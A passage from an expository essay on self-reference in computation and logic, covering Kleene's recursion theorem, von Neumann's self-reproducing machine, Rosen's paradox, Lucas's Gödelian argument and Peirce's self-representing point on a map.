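So F leaves W(W) unchanged. In Kleene's proof, *q* corresponds to W, s(*y*, *y*) to applying *x* to itself, and *e* = s(*q*, *q*) to W(W). Programs are texts, so a program cannot simply apply a text to itself as W does. The function s performs this step by producing a new text.

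Kleene always called the result "the recursion theorem". Moschovakis credits Rogers with the name "second recursion theorem", which distinguishes the result from another theorem of Kleene's about recursive definitions.

### What the theorem depends on

The proof shows that *e* exists and gives a method for constructing it. Case reports that, in any natural programming system with an efficient way of coding programs, constructing *e* from *p* takes time at most proportional to the length of *p*. The running time of *e* is at most proportional to the length of *p* plus the running time of *p*. So little time is needed because, as the Python program shows, making *e* requires little more than copying *q* twice, and *e* reconstructs its text only once, before it starts on the task.

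The way programs are encoded greatly affects the construction's efficiency. Logicians of Kleene's generation represented a program as a single number, built from powers of primes, and had to factor the number to recover the program. Jones calls such constructions "quite impractical to implement". Following work by Bonfante and Greenbaum, Jones instead represents programs as tree-shaped data. Two places in memory can then refer to the same stored program, so the program doesn't need to be copied and the construction takes a fixed amount of time however long *p* is.

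The coding can also determine whether the theorem holds at all. Logicians call a programming system *acceptable* if it meets three conditions, which Kavvos (2017), in *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion*, sets out:

1. The system has a program for every computable function, total or partial.
2. It has an interpreter for its own programs.
3. It has a computable function s that fixes a program's first input.

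Ordinary general-purpose languages meet all three, and every acceptable system has the recursion theorem.

Kleene's theorem can fail in a system that meets conditions 1 and 2. In 1958 Richard Friedberg constructed a numbered list of programs in which every computable function, total or partial, has exactly one program. The list has an interpreter, so we can choose *p* so that, given (*y*, *x*), it does what program *y* + 1 does on *x*. If Kleene's theorem held, some program *e* would do the same as program *e* + 1. But no two programs on Friedberg's list do the same thing, so the theorem fails.

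Friedberg's system computes the same functions as Python, but it has no computable s. If it had one, it would also meet condition 3, so it would be acceptable and the recursion theorem would hold for it. In Python, adding a comment to a program always gives a different program that does the same thing, whereas Friedberg's list has only one program for each function. A program's access to its own text therefore depends on how the system codes programs, not just on which functions the system can compute.

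Kavvos calls all systems that are not acceptable "somehow pathological", but researchers study them to find out which features of a language the theorem depends on. Greg Riccardi, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on the subject under Case, constructed systems in which Rogers's form holds but Kleene's fails. These systems must lack a computable s, since a computable s is all we needed to get Kleene's form from Rogers's. Kavvos reports that Samuel Moelius, who compared the various forms in detail, concluded that Kleene's is more natural and general.

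James Royer, another of Case's students, compared the theorem with if-then-else, the construction that lets a program do one thing if a condition holds and another if it does not. According to *Machine Self-Reference*, Royer showed that neither can be built from the other alone, but that together they can build every other way of making programs out of programs. Royer's result concerns the *constructive* form of the theorem, which includes a method for finding *e* from *p*. A weaker form says only that *e* exists. Case and Moelius (2011) proved that if-then-else does not complement the weaker form in this way, nor does any other construction whose result depends only on what its component programs compute.

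## Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

A quine produces only text. In the late 1940s the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann (1903–1957) asked whether a physical machine could pick up loose parts and assemble them into another machine like itself. He explained his solution in lectures in 1949 and in a manuscript that he began in 1952 and never finished. The logician Arthur Burks edited and completed both texts, which appeared as von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

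### Why the task looked impossible

Von Neumann began with two opposite opinions that both seem obvious. Living things reproduce, and through evolution they have had descendants far more complicated than they were. But a machine tool is more complicated than anything it makes. To make an object X, a machine needs a complete description of X and rules for acting on that description, so it should always be more complicated than X. If so, each generation of machines would be simpler than the one before.

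He also gave the difficulty in numbers. In his manuscript, a machine is a pattern on an endless grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends only on its own state and those of its four neighbours. To describe a machine, we draw a rectangle around it and list the state of every square inside. Six more numbers give the rectangle's size and position, commas separate the numbers, and a full stop ends the list. If the rectangle has N squares, the list has N + 6 numbers, N + 5 commas and one full stop. Written out on the grid, it fills at least

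2N + 12

squares. A machine in a rectangle of 1,000 squares therefore has a description of at least 2,012 squares, which cannot fit inside it. Enlarging the machine to make room only makes the description longer.

This is the regress argument applied to engineering, and it long remained a standard objection to self-reproducing machines. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a NASA summer study that proposed a self-copying factory on the Moon, lists it among the usual arguments against such machines.

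### Constructor, copier, controller and tape

The version in the lectures, which is easier to picture than the grid, is a machine floating on a liquid among an unlimited supply of spare parts. Burks, working from the notes and memories of people who heard von Neumann speak in 1948, lists eight kinds of part, including girders, muscles that contract on a signal, and devices that weld parts together or cut them apart. Von Neumann warned that there would be nothing left to explain if each part were as capable as a whole organism, and that the details of physics would obscure the question if the parts were single atoms.

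The machine's tape is a chain of girders. At each joint, a protruding girder stands for 1 and a missing one for 0. Any machine X has a description on such a tape, which von Neumann wrote as φ(X).

The machine has three components. The constructor, A, takes a tape φ(X) and builds X from the loose parts. The copier, B, takes any tape and makes copies of it. The controller, C, sets A and B to work in the right order, fastens the finished machine to a tape and cuts the pair loose. None of the three can reproduce itself, because A needs a tape for whatever it builds, B can copy only tapes, and C only starts the others and joins or separates things.

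Von Neumann then attached to this machine the tape that describes it, φ(A+B+C). One cycle runs as follows:

1. C starts B, which uses up the tape and makes three copies of it.
2. C starts A, which follows one of the copies and builds a new A+B+C. This uses up that copy.
3. C fastens the second copy to the new machine and releases it. The third copy stays with the parent.

The process ends with two complete machines, each with a tape. In the lecture, B made only two copies, which left the parent without one, and Burks pointed out that a third copy would fix this. The manuscript uses a simpler arrangement in which reading a tape does not destroy it. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, describes this version of the cycle, in which the machine first builds the new machine from the tape, then copies the tape and attaches the copy.

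In either version the machine uses the tape in two ways. A follows the marks as instructions, such as which part to fetch next and where to weld it. B only checks whether each joint has a protruding girder and reproduces the pattern on a new chain, so it would copy a meaningless tape just as well. The tape describes only A+B+C and does not need to describe itself, because the new machine gets its tape from B. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, likewise credits this double use of the tape with avoiding an endless series of descriptions.

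Von Neumann regarded B as the decisive component. It has a fixed size but can copy a tape of any length, so it can make things larger than itself, which breaks the rule that a maker must be larger than what it makes. The total size is also finite. If A+B+C fits into a rectangle of N squares, the machine and its tape together take up at least 3N + 12 squares and need not take up more.

He also answered the charge that the design is circular. He defined A and B without mentioning any particular X, and C so that it works for every X. He let X be A+B+C only after defining all three. Kleene's proof avoids circularity in the same way.

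The grid version still had a small circularity. The tape has to specify how far from the parent to place the new machine, and this distance must be large enough to keep the two machines and their tapes apart. A larger distance takes more digits to write, which lengthens the tape, but the number of digits grows much more slowly than the distance itself. If the rest of the tape takes up 300,000 squares, a distance of 400,000 adds only six decimal digits, bringing the tape to 300,006 squares, still well below 400,000. Von Neumann noted that placing the new machine above or below the parent would also avoid the problem, because the tape is long but thin.

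### Comparison with a quine

Each component has a counterpart in the two-line Python quine, whose lower line is `print(s % s)`:

| Machine | Quine | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Tape φ(A+B+C) | Stored string `s` | Describes everything except itself |
| Constructor A | The operator `%`, copying the ordinary characters of `s` | Turns the description into the thing described |
| Copier B | The gap `%r`, which inserts `s` in quotation marks | Reproduces the description unchanged |
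| Controller C | The lower line as a whole | Puts the two results together |

The quine is simpler than von Neumann's machine. Its string is already almost the text it describes, whereas A has to assemble girders and muscles by following rows of 0s and 1s. Python also provides the quine's `%` and `%r`, while von Neumann had to show that A and B could be built from ordinary parts.

Like comments added to the quine, changes to the machine pass to the next generation only if they are made in the stored description. Von Neumann considered random damage, which he called mutation. If something breaks in A, B or C, the machine usually cannot reproduce fully. If a mark on the tape changes, the machine builds a modified offspring, which may be sterile or pass the change on.

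To show how a machine could pass on a change, von Neumann added a fourth component, D, which can be any machine. The tape now describes A+B+C+D, and each cycle produces a D as well as a new copy of the rest. An error in the part of the tape that describes D gives offspring that reproduce normally but make a slightly different D. Von Neumann thought that self-reproduction should include the ability to pass on such changes, partly because a growing crystal would otherwise count as self-reproducing.

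This machine can reproduce itself because it can build anything describable, including itself. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) stresses that the rules of the grid must therefore be capable of arbitrary computation. Reproduction alone requires less, and researchers have since found much smaller patterns that copy themselves but cannot build anything else. Von Neumann guessed that a machine made of a dozen or two kinds of simple parts would need millions of parts to build a machine as complex as itself.

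Nobody could run the grid version in von Neumann's lifetime. *From Idea to Reality* repeats a 1955 estimate that the machine and its tape would occupy about 200,000 squares. Pesavento and R. Nobili built the first running version in 1994, according to Pesavento's *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*. They added to von Neumann's rules for the grid to simplify the design.

### Why he copied a description

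The machine might not have needed a tape if B could copy A+B+C directly. Von Neumann considered this twice and gave different reasons against it each time.

In his lectures, von Neumann has B copy a tape rather than the machine itself mainly for convenience. A tape is a single line, so B can work from one end to the other. The parts of a machine connect in all directions, which makes it hard to track which ones B has already dealt with. He added that any device for copying an object would have to work out a description first and then build from it, so it is simpler to start with the description.

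The manuscript gives a deeper reason. To find out what state a square is in, B has to send it a signal and observe the reaction. The squares of a tape are nearly inert, so the signal affects nothing else. In a working machine, a signal sent to one square may set off activity that changes other squares before B can examine them. Copying requires an original that does not change while it is being examined, so the tape stands in for the machine. A machine that tried to write its own tape by examining itself would face the same problem, because it would be examining active parts.

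Von Neumann went further and called it "very likely" that every procedure for copying a machine without a description would fail, because it would probably lead to contradictions "of the Richard type". He didn't explain this beyond planning to add a footnote on Alan Turing, and Burks reconstructed what he probably meant.

Jules Richard's paradox concerns phrases that define yes-or-no questions about whole numbers, such as "is *x* odd?". Suppose we number all such phrases. The phrase "the opposite of the answer that phrase number *x* gives for *x*" also defines a yes-or-no question, so it has a number, say 50. Its answer for 50 must then be the opposite of its own answer for 50. Burks concludes that no consistent language can contain both such a list and this phrase.

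Turing's proof about computers has the same form. Suppose we number all programs that print 0s and 1s forever. No program can print the opposite of the *n*th digit of program *n* for every *n*, because it would be on the list itself and would have to differ from itself. But if we had a method for telling which programs print forever, we could use it to compile the list and write that program. So there is no such method.

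Copying does not seem to lead to either contradiction. Turing's proof concerns what programs will do, while a copier needs only a record of a machine's parts and how they fit together. Von Neumann may have been thinking of machines that respond to inspection by changing whatever the inspector has just recorded. No inspector could record such a machine correctly, so a copier for *all* working machines may well be impossible. But self-reproduction needs only one machine that can examine itself, and it can be one that does not change during inspection.

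### A machine that inspects itself

In the 1970s Richard Laing designed machines of this kind. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe one that consists of a string of simple components in four segments: a special-purpose constructor, a destroyer, an optional segment that may contain anything, and a general-purpose constructor. It has no stored description of itself. It reproduces in seven steps:

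1. The special-purpose constructor builds four helpers: an analyser, an inferrer, a second general-purpose constructor and a second destroyer.
2. The analyser identifies the components of the original string. The inferrer uses these findings to direct the second constructor, which builds an emitter, a device that can produce a description of the string.
3. The emitter produces the description.
4. The second destroyer removes the emitter.
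5. The original destroyer removes the four helpers.
6. The original general-purpose constructor follows the description and builds a copy of all four segments.
7. The original destroyer removes the description.

Freitas and Gilbreath record, alongside the regress, the objection that a machine can never inspect itself completely because the part that does the inspecting cannot inspect itself. They reply that several parts could share the inspection. Laing's machine avoids the problem because its analyser is not one of the four segments that the machine has to copy, so the analyser does not need to inspect itself. The special-purpose constructor, which can build an analyser, is one of those segments, and the analyser examines it like any other.

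Unlike in von Neumann's design, the description here is made from the machine as it is at the time. The offspring therefore inherits any changes to its parent, as Laing noted. Similarly, if a program prints its own source file, a comment added anywhere in the file appears in the output. Peter Silcox, whom Freitas and Merkle cite, warned that a chance fault could disable the component meant to prevent such changes, and that all later generations would inherit the fault.

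Reproduction by inspection has requirements that a tape avoids. The inspector must be able to identify every type of part, but a machine in von Neumann's grid cannot read all the states of another machine it meets, so Freitas and Merkle conclude that the grid would have to be redesigned. The inspected machine must also remain passive, and if the inspecting arm has to push through it, the arm must restore whatever it disturbs. This is von Neumann's requirement that the original stay still, which Laing's approach satisfies without a tape.

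Access is another problem. Friedman, an engineer also quoted by Freitas and Merkle, thought inspection was practical on a grid or among parts with serial numbers, but could not see how sensors would reach the interior of a machine made of enormous numbers of molecules. The approach has been physically demonstrated at least once, on a small scale. Suthakorn and Chirikjian built a transistor circuit out of LEGO whose layout supplies the commands for assembling a replica, although the robot that assembles it is not copied.

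### Rosen's paradox

In 1959, about ten years after von Neumann's design became known, the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued that the idea of a self-reproducing machine "appears to contain an internal inconsistency". Rosen identified a machine with its *behaviour function*, the rule that gives the machine's output for each input. If a machine can produce itself, he reasoned, its behaviour function must belong to its own *range*, the set of all the function's outputs.

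We can picture a function as a table with inputs on the left and outputs on the right. In the table for Rosen's function, one of the outputs would be the whole table. That output would contain another copy of the table, and so on, as with Royce's map of England.

Ludwig Wittgenstein had made a related claim in remark 3.333 of the *Tractatus* (1921). He wrote that no function can be its own argument, or input, because the sign for a function already contains a pattern for its argument and cannot contain itself. His remark concerns a function's input, while Rosen's argument concerns its output. Neither holds for every notion of function, since in the lambda calculus any function can be applied to itself.

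The systems theorist Lars Löfgren examined both claims in *An Axiomatic Explanation of Complete Self-Reproduction* (1968). He asked whether set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, allows such functions. He distinguished *symbiotic* self-reproduction, in which two or more different things produce one another in a circle, from *atomic* self-reproduction, in which a single thing, applied to itself, produces itself.

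Set theorists define a function as a set of (input, output) pairs. An atomic self-reproducer π takes π to π, so the pair (π, π) is a member of π. Under the usual definition of a pair, (π, π) is the set {{π}}. So π is a member of {π}, which is a member of {{π}}, which is a member of π. Löfgren found similar but longer loops in the symbiotic case.

The axiom of foundation, which Löfgren calls the axiom of restriction, forbids such loops. It requires every non-empty set S to have a member that shares no member with S. The set made up of the three sets in the loop has no such member, because each of the three contains another. Under this axiom, then, Rosen is right that no function can belong to its own range.

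But the axiom of restriction does not follow from the rest of set theory. Löfgren worked in NBG, a set theory named after its creators, von Neumann, Paul Bernays and Kurt Gödel. If the other axioms of NBG are consistent, they remain so whether we add the axiom of restriction or its denial. These axioms therefore cannot prove that either kind of self-reproducer exists. Work by Ernst Specker and Petr Hájek shows that they cannot rule out either kind. Löfgren credits Dana Scott with pointing him to this work.

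For the atomic case, Löfgren also used another set theory, W. V. Quine's New Foundations. He made his definition stricter and showed that an atomic self-reproducer is then exactly a set whose only member is itself. Scott had already proved that the axioms of New Foundations neither imply nor exclude such sets, so anyone who wants atomic self-reproduction has to assume it as a new axiom. Löfgren concluded that Rosen had mistaken an unprovable claim for a contradictory one.

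In 1966, S. G. Guttman had tried to avoid the paradox by letting a machine produce one slightly different from itself. Löfgren replied that a small difference is not enough. If the offspring can do everything its parent can and something more, its table includes all the pairs in the parent's table. One of these pairs has the offspring as its output, so the offspring's table again contains itself.

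Rosen's argument does not apply to von Neumann's machine. The constructor's table has a row for every possible tape, with a finite arrangement of parts as the output. In the row for φ(A+B+C), the output is A+B+C, a collection of girders, muscles and so on. The table therefore contains the machine but not itself. Similarly, a quine outputs its own text, a finite string, and not the function that the text computes. Rosen's conclusion follows only if we treat a machine and its behaviour function as the same thing.

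Löfgren agreed that machines like von Neumann's raise no logical difficulty, and remarked that this follows easily from Kleene's recursion theorem. He called their reproduction "second-level" because they depend on things they do not produce, such as the spare parts. Von Neumann had openly taken the parts as given, and said that this had perhaps thrown out the more important half of the problem.

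## Does a program contain its self-description or produce it?

To test the regress argument on the two-line quine, we have to decide what the system and the model are. Let the system be the program's 40-character text, and let the model be the 20-character string that Python stores as `s`.

A complete model represents every part of the system, and the string represents every part of the program. Each of the 17 characters outside the quotation has a counterpart in the string, and the gap `%r` stands for the 23 characters of the quotation. The string is itself part of the program, so it also has to represent itself, which it does through the gap. Premise 4 of the argument is that the model of the model is a further part of the system, separate from the model. This premise fails because the quine contains no smaller string that describes the stored one. Python fills the gap from the string itself,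 so the string is its own model and the series of models has only one member.

Premise 4 assumes that a system can represent a part of itself only by storing something else that stands for it, but a program can also copy the part when needed or compute it from other parts. The lecture notes *W13 L3 the Recursion Theorem* (Swarthmore College, 2020) have an example for Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. The machine runs routine A, then routine B. A writes the description of B on the tape. B reads it and works out the description of A, which is easy because A does nothing except write that string. B then joins the two descriptions. If the designer had stored a description of A inside B instead, A would have to be longer than B and B longer than A.

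The three-line program that prints its own length, 87, works the same way. Its first line acts as A, and its other two lines act as B. When B starts to run, `y` holds B's text, which is 39 characters long. The program has no stored copy of the other 48 characters (the first line and its line break), so it builds them from `y`.

None of this contradicts Royce's claim that only an infinite whole can match one-to-one with a proper part of itself. The quine's data part has 23 characters and the whole program has 40, so they cannot match one-to-one. Most characters of the stored string stand for two places in the program, one in the code and one in the quotation. By Royce's standard this makes the string an inexact map. But the string loses no information, because the two places hold the same character, whereas a map of England on which one mark stands for a hundred squares of ground loses whatever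 differs among those squares. A program that repeats itself can have a shorter description, and a quine's quotation repeats its code.

### Case's robot and its writing board

A defender of the regress argument can accept all this and still deny that the quine contains a model of itself. On this view, the stored string is only a recipe for the full text, which doesn't exist until the program produces it.

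Case holds something like this view about machines in general. He draws the regress for a machine and concludes that the machine would have to be infinite, and so would not be a machine. But he says a machine can make a model of itself *outside* itself.

His example is a robot with a transparent front that stands before a mirror and a writing board that can be expanded as needed. The robot can see its whole internal mechanism in the mirror, and it copies the mechanism onto the board piece by piece, correcting for the reversal of left and right. The robot uses the board for all its calculations, so the board also has ordinary arithmetic on it, such as 172 × 123. When the copy is finished, the robot can do anything with it that a program could do with other data.

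In Kleene's theorem, *e* corresponds to the robot, *x* to the other data on the board, and *p* to whatever use the robot makes of its copy. The mirror matches the theorem least well, because a robot that reads its mechanism off a mirror is like a program that opens its own source file, and both rely on outside equipment. Case's alternative is for the program to copy itself "like a bacterium", without looking, as in the proof of the theorem. *Machine Self-Reference* recommends this method for programs that have no mirror.

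Case is right about verbatim copies. An 87-character text cannot fit all 87 characters into a shorter part of itself, and counting shows this without any regress. But he also concludes that a machine cannot contain a complete *model* of itself. A program that stores a shorter text from which it can compute its own full text is a counterexample.

### Before the run and after it

The board is outside the robot only because Case draws the boundary there. We normally count a computer's memory as part of the computer, and we could count the board as part of the robot. The finished copy would then be inside the machine.

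The 87-character program illustrates the benefit of this. Suppose the computer keeps the program's text in memory while running it, and that we ignore everything else in memory, including the input.

| Moment | What the memory holds | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| Before the upper line runs | The program's text | 87 |
| After the upper line | The text and `y` | 126 |
| After the middle line | The text, `y` and `e` | 213 |

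The string `e` is an exact copy of the program's text. If the system is the text, then `e` describes all of it but is not part of it. If the system is everything in memory, then `e` is part of it but describes only 87 of its 213 characters. Wherever we draw the boundary, the system does not contain a full copy of itself.

After the run, the machine contains a full copy of the program, and the copy is still accurate because the program's text does not change. So a model of the program does end up inside the machine. A model of the whole memory would be a model of the configuration, and would have to include `e` itself.

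The usual conventions for Turing machines fit Case's view. A Turing machine's description lists its rules but not the contents of its tape, so a machine that writes its own description on the tape writes it outside itself.

Later on the same slides, Case moves the boundary by attaching the mirror and board to the robot's front, which makes them part of what he calls a "new robot". He also makes the mirror adjustable, so that the robot can let in more light from outside or see more of its own mechanism. He doesn't return to the regress there, and it need not come back, because the mirror shows the mechanism behind it and not the mirror itself. Case wanted a picture of human self-awareness, which he calls "less complete" than the machine's. He points out that people notice their inner speech, mental images and bodily feelings but not their own nerve cells.

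### The interpreter that the text leaves out

The quine's 40 characters do not explain what `print` does, so someone who doesn't know Python can't understand them and a computer without a Python interpreter can't run them. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of lecture notes from Binghamton University, makes the general point that reproduction from a description requires a language and a physical structure that carries out the description. One could therefore object that the self-describing system is the program together with its interpreter, and that the quine describes only the smaller part of it.

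A programmer can partly answer this objection by including the interpreter in the quine, since a quine can carry any extra code. The interpreter may be short. *MIND VERSUS GODEL* (Bojadziev 2006) gives the example of Prolog, a language in which running a program means searching for a proof. A definition of what Prolog can prove takes just a few clauses of Prolog. A Prolog quine could include this definition and print it along with the rest of its code.

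The definition would not help a reader who did not already know Prolog. The same problem arises with a Python interpreter written in Python that handles each `+` in a program by applying `+` to the two numbers. If `+` meant multiplication on the computer running it, the interpreter would multiply. The interpreter's text is the same either way, so nobody could learn from it alone what `+` does.

Adding more text cannot remove this dependence on an interpreter, since something outside the text always has to run it. Unlike the regress Royce described, this dependence doesn't make the description infinite, and it applies equally to descriptions of other things. A map of France on a table in England also depends on a reader who knows that blue means water. A quine describes itself completely relative to a fixed interpreter.

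The objection is weaker against von Neumann's machine, because its tape describes the constructor that reads the tape. The tape leaves out only the loose parts and the laws they obey.

### Lederberg's objection to von Neumann

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1955) discussed this remainder in letters to von Neumann. In a draft paper, he had written that von Neumann's model depends on "the correct array of organized parts", adding in brackets that the information already in those parts perhaps begged the question of how living things reproduce.

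Von Neumann (1955) replied on 8 August that he could not agree with the remark in brackets, and gave this argument:

1. Fix a medium M, which in the grid version is the empty grid with its rules.
2. For any machine A, there is a machine A′ that, when we place it in M, keeps producing copies of itself and also produces A.
3. M does not depend on A, so the information about A cannot be in M.
4. A′ can produce A, so the information about A must be in A′.
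5. M therefore cannot contain the information in A′, even though A′ reproduces itself.

It matters whether the language or the program is chosen first. Suppose the designers of a programming language add a command `Z` that prints the letter Z. The program `Z` is then a one-character quine, but the language's definition of the command supplies the output. This is the situation Lederberg suspected, and von Neumann's argument excludes it because he fixed the medium first and then let A be any machine. Python was likewise not designed around the 40-character quine.

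Lederberg answered two days later that he had meant the physical parts. Whatever the logic allowed, he suspected that any working model someone could build would have considerable information in its parts, and he saw this as no different from any organism, whose self-sufficiency is also limited. He also questioned von Neumann's fourth step, asking how the information could be said to be in A′ alone if A′ produces A only when it is in M. He conceded that his objections could be met if "information" meant the rule by which A′ behaves in a suitable medium. But an experimenter sees only whether a given combination works, and Lederberg did not know how to tell whether a failed one lacked instructions or material.

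We can put a limit on how much a medium contributes by comparing programming languages. Suppose someone writes an interpreter for a rich language in a plain one, and it is *c* characters long. Any program of *n* characters in the rich language then becomes a program of about

*n* + *c*

characters in the plain one, namely the interpreter with the program attached. The rich language can therefore shorten a program by at most about *c* characters, however long the program is. If a machine's description is many times longer than *c*, nearly all the information has to be in the description, as von Neumann held. With small programs Lederberg's suspicion is justified. The quine has 40 characters, while the source code of the usual Python interpreter runs to millions.

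Kleene's theorem accounts for only part of von Neumann's machine, although *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the machine a direct consequence of the theorem. The paper's derivation uses Rogers's form of the theorem and lets *f*(*x*) be the procedure that constructs a machine from the description *x*. The theorem then supplies a suitable description *e*, but not anything that can carry out the construction. Von Neumann had to design that separately.

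### What a complete self-description covers

A program's self-description is complete if every character of the program's text can be worked out from it, given a fixed interpreter. The stored string of a quine meets this condition, and so does the copy on Case's board. Neither describes the interpreter or the contents of memory at a given moment.

A complete description in this sense still leaves many facts about the program unstated. Case distinguishes low-level self-models, such as a machine's full wiring diagram, from higher-level ones, which describe how it tends to behave. His higher-level examples are a machine's "I compute a strictly increasing mathematical function" and a person's "I'm grumpy, upon arising, 85% of the time."

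Case considers the low-level model more basic, because a strong enough mathematical theory with access to it may be able to prove the higher-level facts. The program that prints 87 is a very simple example, since it works out its own length from its text. People, by contrast, know a good deal about their habits but almost nothing about how their brains are wired.

### Lucas and the machine with a new part

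The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) that minds cannot be machines. His main argument relies on Gödel's theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with mechanical rules of proof. For any consistent system strong enough for simple arithmetic, there is a formula that in effect means "this formula is unprovable in the system". The system cannot prove the formula, so the formula is true. Lucas held that every machine corresponds to such a system, so for every consistent machine there is a truth that the machine cannot produce but a mind can see.

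Near the end, Lucas argues that a machine can be made to "consider" its own performance, but that it "cannot take this 'into account' without thereby becoming a different machine", because it needs a new part. He holds that a conscious being needs no extra part. It can know something, know that it knows it, and so on for as long as anyone cares to ask, and he sees no vicious regress in this.

The claim does apply to machines that people extend afterwards. If a programmer measures a program and then adds a line that depends on the measurement, the new line changes the program and may make the measurement wrong. Two programs that each store the other's hash have the same problem.

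Kleene's theorem shows that a machine need not be extended in this way, because the program *e* applies *p* to its own text without changing. The program that prints 87 measures its length with `print(len(e))`. That code was in the program from the start, and its 13 characters are included in the 87.

Lucas could reply that he wrote of the machine's *performance*, meaning what it can establish as true, whereas *e* has access only to its text. A machine can use its own text to construct its own Gödel formula, but if it is consistent, it cannot prove that formula. *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Lucas's argument always concerns a machine with one particular specification. Adding the formula to the machine's axioms would produce a different machine, with a new specification and a Gödel formula of its own. Lucas thus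 has a good case that a machine must change to accept its own Gödel formula, but not that it must change to consider itself.

Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, treats a machine's knowledge as a set of sentences that some program can list and that contains everything that follows from them. Philosophers and logicians, including Lucas, had argued that such a machine cannot know which program lists its knowledge. According to Alexander, their proofs always assume that the machine knows that whatever it knows is true.

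We can show in a few steps that the two kinds of knowledge conflict. Suppose the machine knows that program *n* lists exactly what the machine knows, and that everything it knows is true. Let G be the sentence "program *n* does not list G".

1. If the machine knows G, then G is true, so program *n* does not list G.
2. Program *n* lists everything the machine knows, so in that case the machine does not know G.
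3. It follows that the machine does not know G, and that program *n* does not list G.
4. This is exactly what G states, so G is true.

Every step uses only things the machine knows. It therefore knows G, which contradicts step 3.

Alexander kept the assumption that the machine knows its own code and gave up the other one. For each number *n* he wrote down a set of axioms, including logic, arithmetic and the statement that the machine knows exactly what program *n* lists. Another program, *f*(*n*), lists everything that follows from these axioms. For most *n* the two programs list different things, so the statement about program *n* is false. The recursion theorem guarantees an *n* for which the two lists are the same. The resulting machine knows its own code, and everything it knows is true, but it does not know that everything it knows is true. Whenever it knows something, it also knows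 that it knows it, and this one rule gives it the endless series that Lucas considered a mark of conscious beings.

Timothy Carlson had earlier proved the complementary result that a machine can know both that everything it knows is true and that it has *some* code, as long as it does not know which code. Alexander also reports that there are infinite sequences of machines in which each machine knows the code of every machine in the sequence and knows that everything the earlier machines know is true. So a machine can know both the code and the truthfulness of a different machine.

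These results show where Lucas's comparison goes wrong. He thinks a mind can properly and reasonably assert its own consistency, but some machines can do the corresponding thing if they don't know their own code. People don't know theirs either, so Carlson's result leaves open the possibility that we are such machines. Bojadziev reports that Gödel came to a similar view. He first thought his theorems showed minds to be superior to machines, and later held only that if some machine can equal the mind, nobody can prove that it does.

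The American philosopher Judson Webb criticised Lucas on other grounds. In *Metamathematics and the Philosophy of Mind* (1968), he set out to refute Lucas's use of Gödel's theorem to separate conscious beings from unconscious ones. Webb had tried several times to refute mechanism, the view that minds are machines, and recalled in *Mechanism, Mentalism and Metamathematics* that these attempts had taught him how "double-edged" arguments from incompleteness are.

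Lucas considered a machine that keeps adding its own Gödel formulas as axioms. Even if it added infinitely many, he pointed out, the enlarged system would have a further Gödel formula, which a mind could see to be true. No program can name every stage of this process, so the machine must fall behind somewhere. Webb replied, in a passage Bojadziev quotes, that there is "not the slightest reason" to suppose a machine could not get as far as a mind does. Bojadziev doubts that the question should depend on such a race, and thinks the ability to reflect on oneself matters more than how far it reaches. Lucas wrote a rejoinder to Webb. Webb (1983), in *Gödel's theorems and Church's thesis*, called his own criticism "uneven" and the later, more refined attempts to refute mechanism "still inconclusive".

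## Copies within copies without end

A quine needs only one model because its stored string also stands for itself, so it avoids Royce's endless series of maps. Whether finite means can produce such a series is a separate question, and the answer depends on the material. The copies shrink on a continuous surface, stay the same size in a compressed file, and grow on a tiled floor.

### The point that maps itself

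The nested maps close in on a spot that coincides with its own image, and a short equation gives its position. Suppose the map is drawn at 1:10 and lies the same way round as the country, with its western edge at distance *a* from the west coast. A place at distance *x* from the coast appears on the map at a tenth of that distance from the map's edge, so its image lies *a* + *x*/10 from the coast. If the place coincides with its image, then

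*x* = *a* + *x*/10,

so 0.9*x* = *a* and *x* = *a*/0.9.

With *a* equal to 300 km, this again gives 333.333… km. In a country 1,000 km wide, *a* can be anything from 0 to 900 km, and the spot moves from the west coast to the east coast as *a* grows.

If the map-maker gives the map a half turn, the west coast appears on the map's eastern edge. If the map covers the ground between 300 and 400 km from that coast, the equation becomes *x* = 400 − *x*/10, and the spot lies 363.636… km from the coast.

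The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described this spot in lectures at Harvard in 1903, in a passage later printed as *Degenerate Thirdness*. His map may distort the provinces to any extent, provided that neighbouring parts stay neighbours, places on the ground and on the map correspond one to one, and the map shows every speck on every grain of sand. He concluded that one point lies in all the nested maps and is "the map of itself". He said he had used the idea in this way thirty years earlier, but credited it neither to Royce nor to himself.

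Peirce also required the country to have a single boundary line, and his conclusion depends on this. If a ring-shaped country surrounds a foreign lake, its map can be a narrower ring around the same lake, turned by a quarter of a circle. The maps still nest without end, but each place is shown a quarter of the way around the lake from where it is, so no point on the map lies at the place it represents.

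If a map can be distorted without limit, more than one point can also represent itself. A map could show one district at full size and in its true position, and squeeze the rest of the country into a border around it. Every map in the series would then contain the whole district, and every spot in the district would represent itself. At a uniform scale of 1:10, each map is a tenth as wide as the one before, so only one spot can lie on all of them.

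Peirce saw the point as a picture of the mind. He held that a sign represents an object *to* something that interprets it. In the series, each map represents the country to the next map, which shows it as a map. The common point represents only itself, and only to itself. He called this point "the precise analogue of pure self-consciousness", meaning a bare feeling that represents itself to itself as a representation. He admitted that this sounds like nonsense, and classed it as the most degenerate, or weakened, form of representation.

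Peirce illustrated the difficulty with a story about a minister who began a prayer to an "All-Sufficient, Self-Sufficient, Insufficient God". The point on the map that represents itself is self-sufficient because it needs nothing else to represent or to be represented to. Peirce argued that if it were also all-sufficient, it would be no representation at all, but it is "only a point upon a continuous map", not a complete representation. So a thing can represent itself exactly without a regress, but this point shows nothing about the rest of the country.

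Two numbers, the scale and *a*, fix the east–west position of every map in the series, but the maps can all exist only if the ground is infinitely divisible.

### An archive that unpacks to itself

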